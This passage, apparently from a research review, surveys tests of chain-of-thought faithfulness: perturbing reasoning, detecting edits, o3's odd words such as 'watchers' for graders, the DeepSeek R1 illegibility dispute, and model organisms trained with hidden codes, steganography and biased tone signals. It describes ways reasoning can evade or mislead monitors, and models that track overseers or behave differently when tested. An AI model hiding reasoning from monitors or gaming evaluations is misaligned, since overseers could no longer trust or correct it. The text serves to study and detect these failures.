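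The same design would work for a hidden code with a backup. In the earlier example where the choice between "customer" and "client" backs up the list format, scrambling the nouns first would show that the reader can also use the format.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect in either condition. On MATH problems, they found scores of 0.005 or less for nearly 30% of steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B. Even some self-checks were decorative. When the numbers before these checks were wrong, the model still gave the wrong answer, even though the check itself was correct.

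They then tested the ranking by removing many steps together. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after losing the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. This is good evidence that the low-scoring steps were mostly dispensable as a group, which deleting one step at a time can't show.

"Decorative" is still too strong for some of these steps. Because the model has to answer immediately, the score can't detect a step's influence on what the model writes next. Sentence 13 in the base-16 problem would probably have scored close to zero, although it turned a failing solution into a successful one. Every step also scores low when the model doesn't need its reasoning, a weakness that Bentham and colleagues found in earlier measures.

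### Do models notice the edits?

A model that detects a change to its reasoning might become more careful, or suspect a test and deliberately behave differently. The difference D would then partly measure its reaction to tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could detect such changes: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They used 198 graduate-level science questions, 200 questions from a broader exam and the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

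The researchers edited half of the reasoning chains and asked the model whether someone had modified its reasoning, so guessing would score 50%. In most tests they warned the model that this might have happened. Accuracy was generally only modestly above 50%, and the difference often wasn't statistically significant. For most models this was true on the two larger question sets even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

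The tests could have missed some ability, because accuracy has to reach about 57% on 200 questions, or about 68% on 30, to differ significantly from guessing. But the models were clearly far from reliable.

The models also did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's, which suggests that they succeeded by spotting something odd in the text rather than through familiarity with their own style. Napa and colleagues tested this further by telling the models that the reasoning had been edited and asking where. On the broad exam, accuracy was in the low single digits for a deleted or reworded step but ranged from 42.5% to 89.5% for an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest.

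When the inserted sentence was related to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, the models' accuracy at telling whether there had been an edit fell well below 50%. Always answering "no" would have scored about 50%, so something besides poor detection may have lowered these scores, such as answers that the automatic scorer couldn't read.

Ordinary edits therefore seem unlikely to make these models say they are being tested. The result may not apply to the strongest models, which Napa and colleagues couldn't include because their developers don't let outsiders write part of the reasoning. Napa and colleagues also cite an informal 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues, in which models rarely flagged edits but did so more often when an edit contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

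A model can respond to an edit without reporting it. It responds whenever the edit changes the next words it predicts, but to report the edit it must also recognise that something is odd, attribute this to tampering and say so. For example, von Recum and colleagues' models wrote extra text after an unrelated paragraph, which an experimenter could measure whether or not the models mentioned the paragraph. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that their edits changed the models' internal activations at later steps, usually without changing the answer.

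Macar and colleagues directly measured an unreported influence by using a hint instead of an edit. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where this hint raised the share of runs giving that answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each chose a reasoning chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept only the first part of the chain and had the model finish it 100 times.

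The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning chain was kept, although it could no longer see the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint.

They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The CVs were identical except for the names, which suggested a Black woman or a White man, among others. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. On average, differences in the reasons the model wrote down accounted for 77.5% of the gap in its decisions between Black women and White men. That figure comes from a statistical model rather than resampling, and the result was significant for only five of the eight CVs.

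Asking a model whether it noticed an edit is therefore a poor way to check that the edit was harmless. A more informative test is to insert a handmade sentence and a resampled one with the same meaning, then compare how much the model writes afterwards, how often it rechecks its work and what it answers.

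## The dispute over unreadable reasoning, 2025 and 2026

In those studies, researchers mostly edited or resampled ordinary sentences. Some reasoning models also write passages that people can't read, and since 2025 researchers have argued about whether the models use them. The best-known examples come from OpenAI's model o3. In one excerpt, o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" in the middle of its reasoning, then repeated words such as "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. If o3's answers depend on such text, that is a hidden dependency that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss.

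### Competing explanations

Developers train reasoning models mostly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes everything in the successful attempts a little more likely. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six ways this could produce strange text, several of which could apply at once.

The strange words might be a useful shorthand. o3 used "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning, and many such small shifts could add up to a new language that helps the model think. If so, removing the words should greatly hurt performance, and their frequencies should follow the same statistical pattern as words in human languages.

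The unreadable passages might instead be left over from training, which is poor at separating what caused a correct answer from what merely came before it. If a model produces a garbled word by chance after some good reasoning and then gets the answer right, training reinforces the garbled word too. If so, removing such text should do little or no harm.

Arun Jose, a researcher who posts as Jozdien, combines the leftover account with filler computation. Jose thinks the strange tokens aren't part of the reasoning, but that the model has learned to do some of its computation while writing them. Jose therefore expects performance to be slightly worse without them. Bronson Schoen, who had read many of o3's transcripts for the study that published them, agreed.

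Another possibility is that writing nonsense helps a model get out of a repetitive line of thought by pushing that line of thought further back in its context. In one excerpt, o3 repeated three words more than ten times each, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then reconsidered and settled the matter. 1a3orn expects such text to come in large blocks and to be rarer in models that can use tools, since a tool call also interrupts the repetition.

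The remaining three causes on the list are deliberate hiding, aimless drift and a clash between learned habits. 1a3orn doubts the first, because o3 uses its odd words whether or not someone might be checking on it. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in normal text when o3 worked on science puzzles, and 6,943 times as common in alignment tests. If the cause is aimless drift, developers could penalise strange language without making the model worse. But DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, reported that rewarding R1 for sticking to one language made it slightly worse. That reward also discouraged readable mixtures of English and Chinese, so the result is only weak evidence about gibberish.

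nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, argues for a further explanation that applies only to some models. Companies that host an open model can easily set it up wrongly, and the model then lapses now and then into "token soup", which looks almost like words drawn at random from its vocabulary. This can happen in the final answer as well as in the reasoning.

The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts for accuracy. 1a3orn discusses only removal, and the other two columns follow from the explanations themselves.

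| Explanation | Delete the text | Replace it with equally long filler | Resample until the text is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Large drop | Large drop | Little change, or a drop if plain words work less well |
| Leftover habit | Little or no drop | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Room to compute | Some drop | Little or no change | Little or no change at equal length |
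| Clearing the context | Some drop | Little or no change | A drop if the model stays stuck |
| Faulty hosting | No drop, perhaps a gain | No drop, perhaps a gain | A gain |

A small drop after deletion would fit several rows. Jose points out that it could also be a false alarm, because a model without the tokens it normally writes is slightly off-distribution. The filler column is more useful for telling the explanations apart, since only the shorthand explanation predicts a large drop there. The correct explanation may also change during training. 1a3orn suggests that strange text could start as a leftover, then help clear the context, and only later acquire a meaning.

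### How gibberish survives training

Two developers have described gibberish spreading in their own models. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code-writing model, found that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it can increase, because some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them. Meta therefore discarded every attempt containing a rare token whose probability was below about one in 950,000, and the gibberish stopped increasing.

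Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, looked at what happens around such tokens. While working through a puzzle about brackets, their small reasoning model would write a single stray token, such as a Chinese or Ethiopic character. The token was unrelated to the text before it, and the text after it mostly continued as if it weren't there. When they stopped the model at these points and checked the probabilities it had assigned, the most likely token was a sensible continuation, often "the".

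The strange token was an improbable one that random sampling had happened to pick. ZAYA1 chooses among 262,272 tokens, and if 260,000 of them each have a one-in-a-million chance, one of them will come up in about a quarter of draws. When Washbourne and colleagues used min-p, a sampling rule that excludes any token far less likely than the top choice, the share of responses with flagged tokens fell from 19.9% to 0.1% in their worst-affected version of the model.

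This is good evidence that the individual tokens weren't a code, because the model had given them very low probability. Comparing accuracy with and without min-p would be an easy way to check that the answers didn't depend on them. But the finding doesn't apply to o3, which repeats the same few dozen odd words across unrelated problems, a pattern that random draws from a large vocabulary wouldn't produce.

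### DeepSeek R1 on two hosts

Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported unreadable text from several open models, including R1. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of the many companies that host the model. nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and found its reasoning readable even on long, hard problems, so the paper's examples looked like a hosting fault.

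Jose had considered this. The hosts that returned readable text seemed to be the ones running a compressed version of R1, which suggested that theirs was the altered model. nostalgebraist checked the saved files and found that the requests to Targon, the host behind the R1 results, had also specified a compressed version.

nostalgebraist then ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita, which as far as anyone could tell used the same degree of compression. The test used 100 graduate-level science questions without their multiple-choice options, with three attempts at each. GPT-4o scored how hard the reasoning was to read, with higher scores for less readable text.

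| R1's results in nostalgebraist's comparison | Targon (original) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Share scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon column comes from Jose's saved data. The paper gave 29.4% for the highest scores, and nostalgebraist couldn't work out why the two figures differ, but both are far above zero.

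The change in readability is too large to be due to chance. Wrong answers fell by 11.5 points, which is about three standard errors if the roughly 300 answers from each host were independent. They aren't fully independent, because each question was attempted three times. Fully correct answers rose by only about four points, which could easily be noise.

Of the 60 original outputs that scored 7 or more, 42 led to wrong answers. On the questions where the three original attempts averaged at least 7, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. nostalgebraist concludes that the gibberish wasn't helping R1 and that Targon's copy was probably the damaged one.

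Those questions were also harder than average, since Novita's error rate on them was well above its overall 28.8%, so difficulty accounts for some of the 42 wrong answers. The gap between 78% and 48% is probably a little exaggerated, because nostalgebraist chose the questions on which Targon's runs had gone badly, and a second set of runs on Targon might also have gone better. Nobody could check this because Targon no longer offered R1.

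In an independent attempt, lbernick (2026), in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also ran Jose's code on Novita and found no garbled text from R1. GPT-4o gave the old transcripts about the same scores as before, so a change in the grader can't explain the difference.

Jose found the re-run convincing. In a comment on it, Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose also regretted not testing the hosts' accuracy first and wrote that the work should have been a blog post about some of the results.

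Jose did defend one point, that unreadable reasoning might still help a model reach the right answer, even if readable reasoning would help it more. That would be worrying, because monitors can't follow such text. Jose had also sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between readability and correctness, although on many individual questions accuracy clearly rose or fell with readability.

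### Two different comparisons

nostalgebraist replied that the two of them had been talking about different comparisons. Let $S_{\text{strange}}$ be the score when the model writes the strange text, $S_{\text{none}}$ the score when it stops reasoning just before that text, and $S_{\text{read}}$ the score when it writes readable reasoning there instead. The two differences are

$$A = S_{\text{strange}} - S_{\text{none}} \qquad B = S_{\text{strange}} - S_{\text{read}}$$

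Suppose a model scores 40% if it stops, 50% with the strange text and 60% with readable text. Then A is +10 points and B is −10 points. The strange text helps the model, but readable text would help it more. Jose's defence is that A may be positive, but nostalgebraist had meant only that B is negative.

The re-run bears on B because it compares runs with a lot of strange text to runs with almost none. It isn't a clean test even of B, because changing the host changes every token in the run, including the final answer. A fault that garbles the reasoning could also cause errors directly, so the gibberish might be a symptom of the fault and cause no errors itself.

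The re-run can't measure A, since nobody cut anything out. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish was useless in this sense too, but calls that a hunch. Testing it would require cutting off one of R1's reasoning chains where the gibberish starts, making the model answer there, and comparing that answer with the one it gives when the gibberish stays in. A third version, with equally long filler in place of the gibberish, would show whether any benefit came from the extra tokens.

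nostalgebraist also suggests a cleaner way to measure B, which is to resample on a single host and keep only the continuations that the grader finds readable. Even this could flatter the readable text. Washbourne and colleagues found that their model was already less certain than usual before a stray token appeared, so gibberish may be most common where the model is about to fail anyway. Starting both kinds of continuation from the same point would remove most of this bias, though some continuations might still become readable because the model had found the solution.

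Jose's paper did test A on another open model, QwQ-32B. lbernick reproduced QwQ's high illegibility scores, so they don't seem to come from faulty hosting. Accuracy fell when Jose cut QwQ's reasoning at the point where it started to become unreadable. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning after that point, and losing that could explain the whole drop.

lbernick also tried giving QwQ a complete chain of reasoning and measuring how often it then answered correctly. Chains with worse legibility scores led to more correct answers, until lbernick took their length into account and the effect disappeared. Longer chains might help because they contain more reasoning or because they contain more tokens, and this test can't distinguish the two.

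Text that looks like nonsense can also be useful. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled the finished reasoning of three models and had them extract an answer from it. Shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than half a point, and shuffling all the words preserved 62% to 89% of the original accuracy. Masking the digits reduced accuracy to zero, while masking the ordinary prose raised it by 4.7 points. The reasoning often contained the answer, so the models may just have been finding the right number. The text was also meaningful English before it was scrambled.

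### What a legibility score measures

All of these comparisons depend on deciding which text is unreadable, and Jose's study used GPT-4o to decide. lbernick had several other models grade the same QwQ transcripts with the same instructions, and their grades differed considerably.

The scores also rise for reasons other than illegibility. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and transcripts with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score. Yet when lbernick had GPT-4o-mini translate a random sample of the foreign passages, the model rated almost all of them coherent in context. Transcripts full of phrases like "wait" and "maybe I" also scored higher, although a confused argument is still readable. Even the three least readable transcripts from Novita received their scores of 5 mainly for chemical notation, repetition and awkward phrasing.

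This makes Jose's cutting test on QwQ even harder to interpret. If the grader marked the start of a passage in Chinese, the cut removed ordinary reasoning, so a drop in accuracy would be expected.

Repetition, however, had no clear effect on the scores. A grader like this could flag a sensible paragraph of Chinese and miss a loop of "disclaim disclaim disclaim". It may be good enough for picking out transcripts that a person should read, which is how lbernick suggests using it, but not for choosing which text to delete in a perturbation test.

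### Separate tests for loops and odd words

Schoen argues that people conflate two claims. Schoen thinks it is almost certainly true that long repetitions of the same words do nothing, but certainly false that the odd words do nothing anywhere they appear. Deleting all the strange text at once would average over the repetitions and the other uses, so a small overall drop could hide a large effect from a few words.

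The better evidence for a working vocabulary comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI. The researchers followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Over that period, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be monitoring or grading it. It also came to use "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluations. These words were hard to find because the sentences around them look normal, and the researchers had to read many transcripts by hand.

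Schoen says the extreme loops are largely missing from these earlier versions of o3 and so seem to have come from the later safety training. nostalgebraist agrees that the loops look useless but still finds the earlier transcripts harder to read than those of any other company's model.

Unusual words and repetitive loops need different edits. For "watchers", an experimenter could replace the word with "graders" in some runs and with an unrelated noun in others. If o3 uses "watchers" to mean graders, then "graders" should make little difference, and the unrelated noun should change what o3 does next. Deleting the word would mostly just break the sentence. For a loop, the experimenter could cut twenty repetitions to one in some runs and replace them with filler of the same length in others.

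Counting can sometimes rule out a code before anyone edits the text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published excerpts of GPT-5's reasoning that contained long runs of dots. StanislavKrym, a commenter on 1a3orn's post, noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots. If a block's length never changes, the length can't encode a number, at least in the parts that METR didn't shorten. The model could still be using the dots for extra computation, and only an edit would show whether it is.

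Outside researchers can't make these edits to o3 or GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't give the public access to their reasoning. They have to work with open models, and it can be hard to get those to produce any gibberish to test, as lbernick found with R1.

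## Trials on models with a known defect, 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows whether o3's answers depend on its odd words, so trying a perturbation test on o3 can't show how good the test is. If accuracy stays the same without the words, the answers may not depend on them, or the test may have missed the dependency. Some researchers have therefore trained models to have a particular defect and tried the tests on those. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study in the laboratory.

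### Why the truth has to be known

Measuring a test's power requires models that definitely have a hidden dependency. Results from ordinary models mix power with two other unknowns. Let π be the share of models with a hidden dependency, β the test's power and α its false-alarm rate. The share of models that the test flags is then

$$q = \pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha$$

Suppose a test flags 30 of 100 models. It may be perfect and have found all 30 models with a dependency. It may have 50% power and have found 30 of 60. Or it may be useless, flagging 30 models when none of the 100 has a dependency. Running the test on model organisms gives its power, β, and running it on healthy models gives its false alarm rate, α. If β is 80% and α is 10%, the estimated share of models with a dependency, π, is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 29%.

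When tests disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. In one common test, the experimenter puts a hint in the prompt and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that much of the reasoning that failed this test, more than half of it for some models, counted as faithful under other measures.

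Expert labels are another possible standard. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) evaluated eleven detection methods on over 1,000 reasoning chains that experts had labelled. But experts can only read the chain and can't observe how the model reached its answer. Labels are also prone to ordinary mistakes. Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation for the benchmark they used swapped the codes for chains with right and wrong answers. They worked out the correct reading partly by checking the stored answers.

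### Three planted defects

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, planted three defects in a small reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They used three kinds of puzzle: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. Another small model scored 15% to 18% on these puzzles without reasoning and at least 92% with it, so correct answers should depend on the reasoning.

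For each kind of puzzle, the researchers trained copies of the model on 5,000 examples. To plant coded reasoning, they rewrote the reasoning chains with a fixed codebook that replaced numbers and key terms, so that in the date puzzles, for example, 1 became "sun" and 2 became "moon". To plant internalised reasoning, in which the model computes without writing down its steps, they paired each question with a chain about a different kind of puzzle, followed by the correct answer. To plant after-the-fact reasoning, they put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write a chain leading up to it. They trained another copy on the ordinary chains as a control.

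They then calculated three scores for each chain. Each score compares $p_{\text{orig}}$, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer after its original reasoning, with the probability of the same answer after an edit.

Necessity measures whether the model needs any reasoning. The edit tells the model to answer without it, which gives $p_{\text{none}}$:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{none}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{none}})}$$

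Substantivity measures whether the content matters. It uses the same formula, but the edit replaces the chain with equally long reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. Paraphrasability measures whether the wording matters. GPT-4o-mini rewords the chain, which gives $p_{\text{para}}$:

$$\text{paraphrasability} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})}$$

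Each score lies between −1 and 1, and zero means that the edit made no difference. Paraphrasability subtracts in the opposite order, so it becomes negative when rewording makes the answer less likely. Liu and colleagues expected the following patterns:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Coded reasoning | Positive | Negative | Positive |
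| Internalised reasoning | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| After-the-fact reasoning | Near zero | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

The model with internalised reasoning should need some text to compute over, but any text of the right length should work. Necessity and substantivity together therefore separate the effect of having tokens from the effect of their content, like the earlier comparison of original reasoning, filler and no reasoning.

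### A score that magnifies small changes

The paraphrasability score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. With $r = \log p_{\text{para}} / \log p_{\text{orig}}$, it simplifies to

$$\text{paraphrasability} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

When the model is almost certain of its answer, $\log p_{\text{orig}}$ is very close to zero, so even a tiny loss of confidence makes r large.

| Probability before rewording | Probability after | r | Score |
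|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 7.6 | −0.77 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 10.0 | −0.82 |

Rewording halves the chance of the original answer in both the first and second rows, but the score is much milder in the first because that answer was less likely to begin with. In the third row, rewording lowers the chance by less than one percentage point, yet the score is worse than in the second.

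By the end of a chain of reasoning, a model often gives its answer a probability near 1, because the last few sentences often state that answer. A strongly negative score could therefore come from a small drop in probability that would hardly ever change the answer. Reporting the drop in probability or accuracy alongside the score would reveal these cases.

### What the scores detected

Liu and colleagues compared each defective model with the healthy one using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On all three kinds of puzzle, the score designed for each defect moved away from the healthy model's score during training. These scores were necessity for after-the-fact reasoning, paraphrasability for coded reasoning, and substantivity for internalised reasoning.

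However, the effect on paraphrasability was small. When the researchers varied the rewording model and its instructions, the coded model's average score was between −0.02 and −0.05. A score of −0.048 corresponds to a fall in probability from 90% to about 89%. One likely reason is that the rewording left much of the code intact. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to preserve the meaning, and it would probably treat "sun" and "moon" as part of it.

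Individual scores also varied by more than the average effect, with standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06. If the healthy model averaged zero with the same spread, a random coded chain would score below a random healthy one 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Detecting the difference between the two averages with 80% power would take roughly 25 to 75 chains from each model. With that many chains, the test could identify a model that reasons in this code, but it would be unreliable for judging a single chain.

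The paraphrase signal was clearest early in training and then faded, most visibly on the grid puzzles. The researchers conclude that developers should run the tests throughout training instead of only at the end. It is unclear whether the signal faded because the test lost power or because the model came to depend less on the code. Liu and colleagues had trouble planting coded and internalised reasoning without lowering accuracy, and a model that can no longer solve a puzzle through its code is less likely to depend on it. The training data contained a code, but that doesn't guarantee that the model used it.

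The prompt used to measure necessity in the model with after-the-fact reasoning asked for no reasoning but still stated the correct answer. Almost any model could copy that answer, so a necessity score near zero was nearly guaranteed. The result confirms that the formula works in an obvious case, but leaves untested whether the score would detect a model that had determined its answer internally before it began to write.

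To test substantivity, the researchers changed both the prompt and the reasoning for two of the three defective models. The coded model's prompt, for instance, normally contained its whole codebook, but in this test it contained an instruction to reason about an unrelated puzzle. Any change in the model's answer could have come from the new prompt, the new reasoning or both. A model that developed a code by itself would also have no codebook in its prompt.

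### Models with planted beliefs

Zaman and Srivastava compared the tests on pairs of models with different false beliefs. The paraphrase test was the most reliable in an early version of their paper, but the filler test ranked first in the published version and was the only one that did better than chance on every task with both models.

The table shows how often each test scored a model's own reason above the other model's in the published results for two models and four tasks. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

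| Test | Average of eight results | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the explanation with dots | 72.9% | 56.1% | 89.3% |
| Cutting the explanation short | 64.8% | 43.5% | 85.9% |
| Inserting a mistake | 54.1% | 40.2% | 63.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 47.9% | 38.5% | 55.6% |

Between versions, the filler test's score on fact-checking questions with the model Gemma rose from 28.0% to 89.3%. The ranking reversed, so it evidently depends on details of the set-up, and the published order also calls for caution.

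The number of tokens contributed little to the filler test's success. The standard version replaced every character with three dots, which made the filler much longer than the explanation. When the researchers replaced the whole explanation with a single group of three dots, the score for Qwen on fact-checking rose from 82.8% to 94.8%. This replacement is almost the same as deleting the explanation, so the test probably measured how much the explanation's content had supported the answer.

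The researchers also made the task easier by planting the beliefs in the prompt, using statements such as "Rihanna is a lawyer". A test could then succeed by detecting whether the explanation matched the prompt. When they instead edited the beliefs into Qwen's weights, the filler test scored no better than chance on fact-checking (49.8%) and counting (49.6%), but still scored 76.8% on analogies.

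The researchers also scripted most of the explanations, because models often left the planted belief out of their own. With explanations Qwen wrote, the paraphrase test came first again, at 51.0% to 67.0%, and the filler test scored 48.5% to 52.8%. The difference between scripted and model-written explanations wasn't statistically significant, so this second reversal may be due to chance.

A low score for the paraphrase test isn't necessarily a fault here. Both explanations in each pair were in plain English with no code, so a faithful rewording should have left both as useful as before. These models had no planted dependence on wording for the test to detect. The result is a fair criticism of paraphrasing as a general measure of faithfulness, but it provides very little evidence about how well paraphrasing can find codes.

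The rewording was sometimes unfaithful. In a published example about whether P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book was *The Hunger Games*, the small model that did the rewording added a sentence giving "no" as the best answer. The original explanation hadn't included an answer in that form, so any effect on the reader could have come from the added sentence.

Planting a belief can fail as well. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other model's. On the analogy task, this was true for fewer than half of the pairs, and they consider the main results there unreliable.

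### Comparing a reader that knows the code with one that doesn't

Anwar and colleagues tried a method on planted codes that requires no rewording. They give the same text to two readers: the model under suspicion and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. For each reader, they measure how much the text improves its score, written $I_{\text{model}}$ and $I_{\text{sentinel}}$. The normalised gap is

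$$1 - \frac{I_{\text{sentinel}}}{I_{\text{model}}}$$

A gap of zero means the text helps both readers equally, and a gap of one means it helps only the suspect model.

Researchers trained one model to track coin flips using "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A second model could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The second model's text raised its own accuracy by 52 points but raised the accuracy of a model without any codewords by only about 4. The gap, meaning the share of the 52-point gain that the other model missed, was 0.92. The first model, which already had half of the code, gained 37 points from the same text, a gap of 0.29. When both readers were the same model, the gap was close to zero, as expected.

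Anwar and colleagues also tested weaker codes. They used a cipher to scramble a chosen share of the words in ordinary reasoning, then gave the scrambled version to the sentinel and the plain version to the other reader. The gap rose smoothly with the share of scrambled words. Neither reader had learned a code, but the experiment shows how the score changes with the size of a hidden dependency, which a test on a single fully coded model can't show.

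The method can mislead if the readers differ in ability. With a smaller sentinel and little scrambling, the gap was negative, because the weaker model gained more from readable reasoning than the stronger one. By the same logic, a stronger sentinel that could already answer most questions would gain less, which could cause a false alarm. A sentinel can also work out the code. When the sentinels had more tokens to think about the coin-flip text, they recovered the codewords more often and the gap shrank.

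In another version of their loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones. It then got about 90% of decisions right, far more than the finances alone allow. The gap was zero because the sentinel interpreted the tone just as well. This is the right result for monitoring, since a monitor could read the signal too. But an official checking only the facts might dismiss the tone as incidental. The method would then miss a hidden dependency that rewriting every summary in a neutral tone should reveal.

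A test that leaves the text unchanged has an advantage when a code can survive rewording. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that codes carried by patterns of reasoning can. A paraphrase test could therefore catch every model with a codebook and still have little power against these codes.

### Would training produce defects like these?

Liu and colleagues taught their models codes by training them on thousands of consistent examples, in which the codebook replaced every number. A code that arose during ordinary training would more likely start with a few words on some problems, mixed with plain reasoning. OpenAI's researchers saw o3's use of "watchers" and similar words grow gradually in this way. Since tests lose power as a dependency gets smaller, they will probably do worse on such a model than on one with a complete codebook.

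Some natural codes could be easier to detect, though. A faithful rewording tends to keep unusual nouns such as "comet" but often changes punctuation and sentence order. If a model stored information in punctuation or sentence order, rewording would destroy more of its code than it did of the planted one. Trials with one kind of code therefore don't give even a reliable upper limit on a test's power against another kind.

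Reinforcement learning against a monitor produces more realistic defects than copying examples does, because the model develops the behaviour under pressure. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that models learn to hide a message in innocent-looking text far more easily than to carry out a calculation inside it. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) likewise found that frontier models couldn't sustain both at once.

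This difference affects which model organisms are worth building. Schulz and colleagues note that training against monitors has produced hidden messages and openly unreadable reasoning, but nobody has yet observed a production model calculating inside text that appears to be about something else. They give three possible reasons: current training may put little direct pressure on the reasoning, models may have too little control over what they write there, or the skill may be hard to learn. Only the difficulty of learning the skill is a lasting obstacle, and even that could weaken as models improve.

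A hidden message may be enough to cause harm. The refund model, for example, can compute its decision before it writes the list. The three bits per kilobyte that survived rewording in 2023 also came from a ready-made message, so they don't show that a model could use the same capacity to reason.

Model organisms could also replace some of the guesses in tests on real models with measurements. Roger's limit for Claude, for instance, assumes that rewording destroyed at least 20% of any code. An experimenter could plant several codes in copies of the same base model, reword their scratchpads with the same instructions, and measure how much of each code survived. They could then mix coded and ordinary scratchpads in different proportions to find the smallest dependency that the comparison between students can detect.
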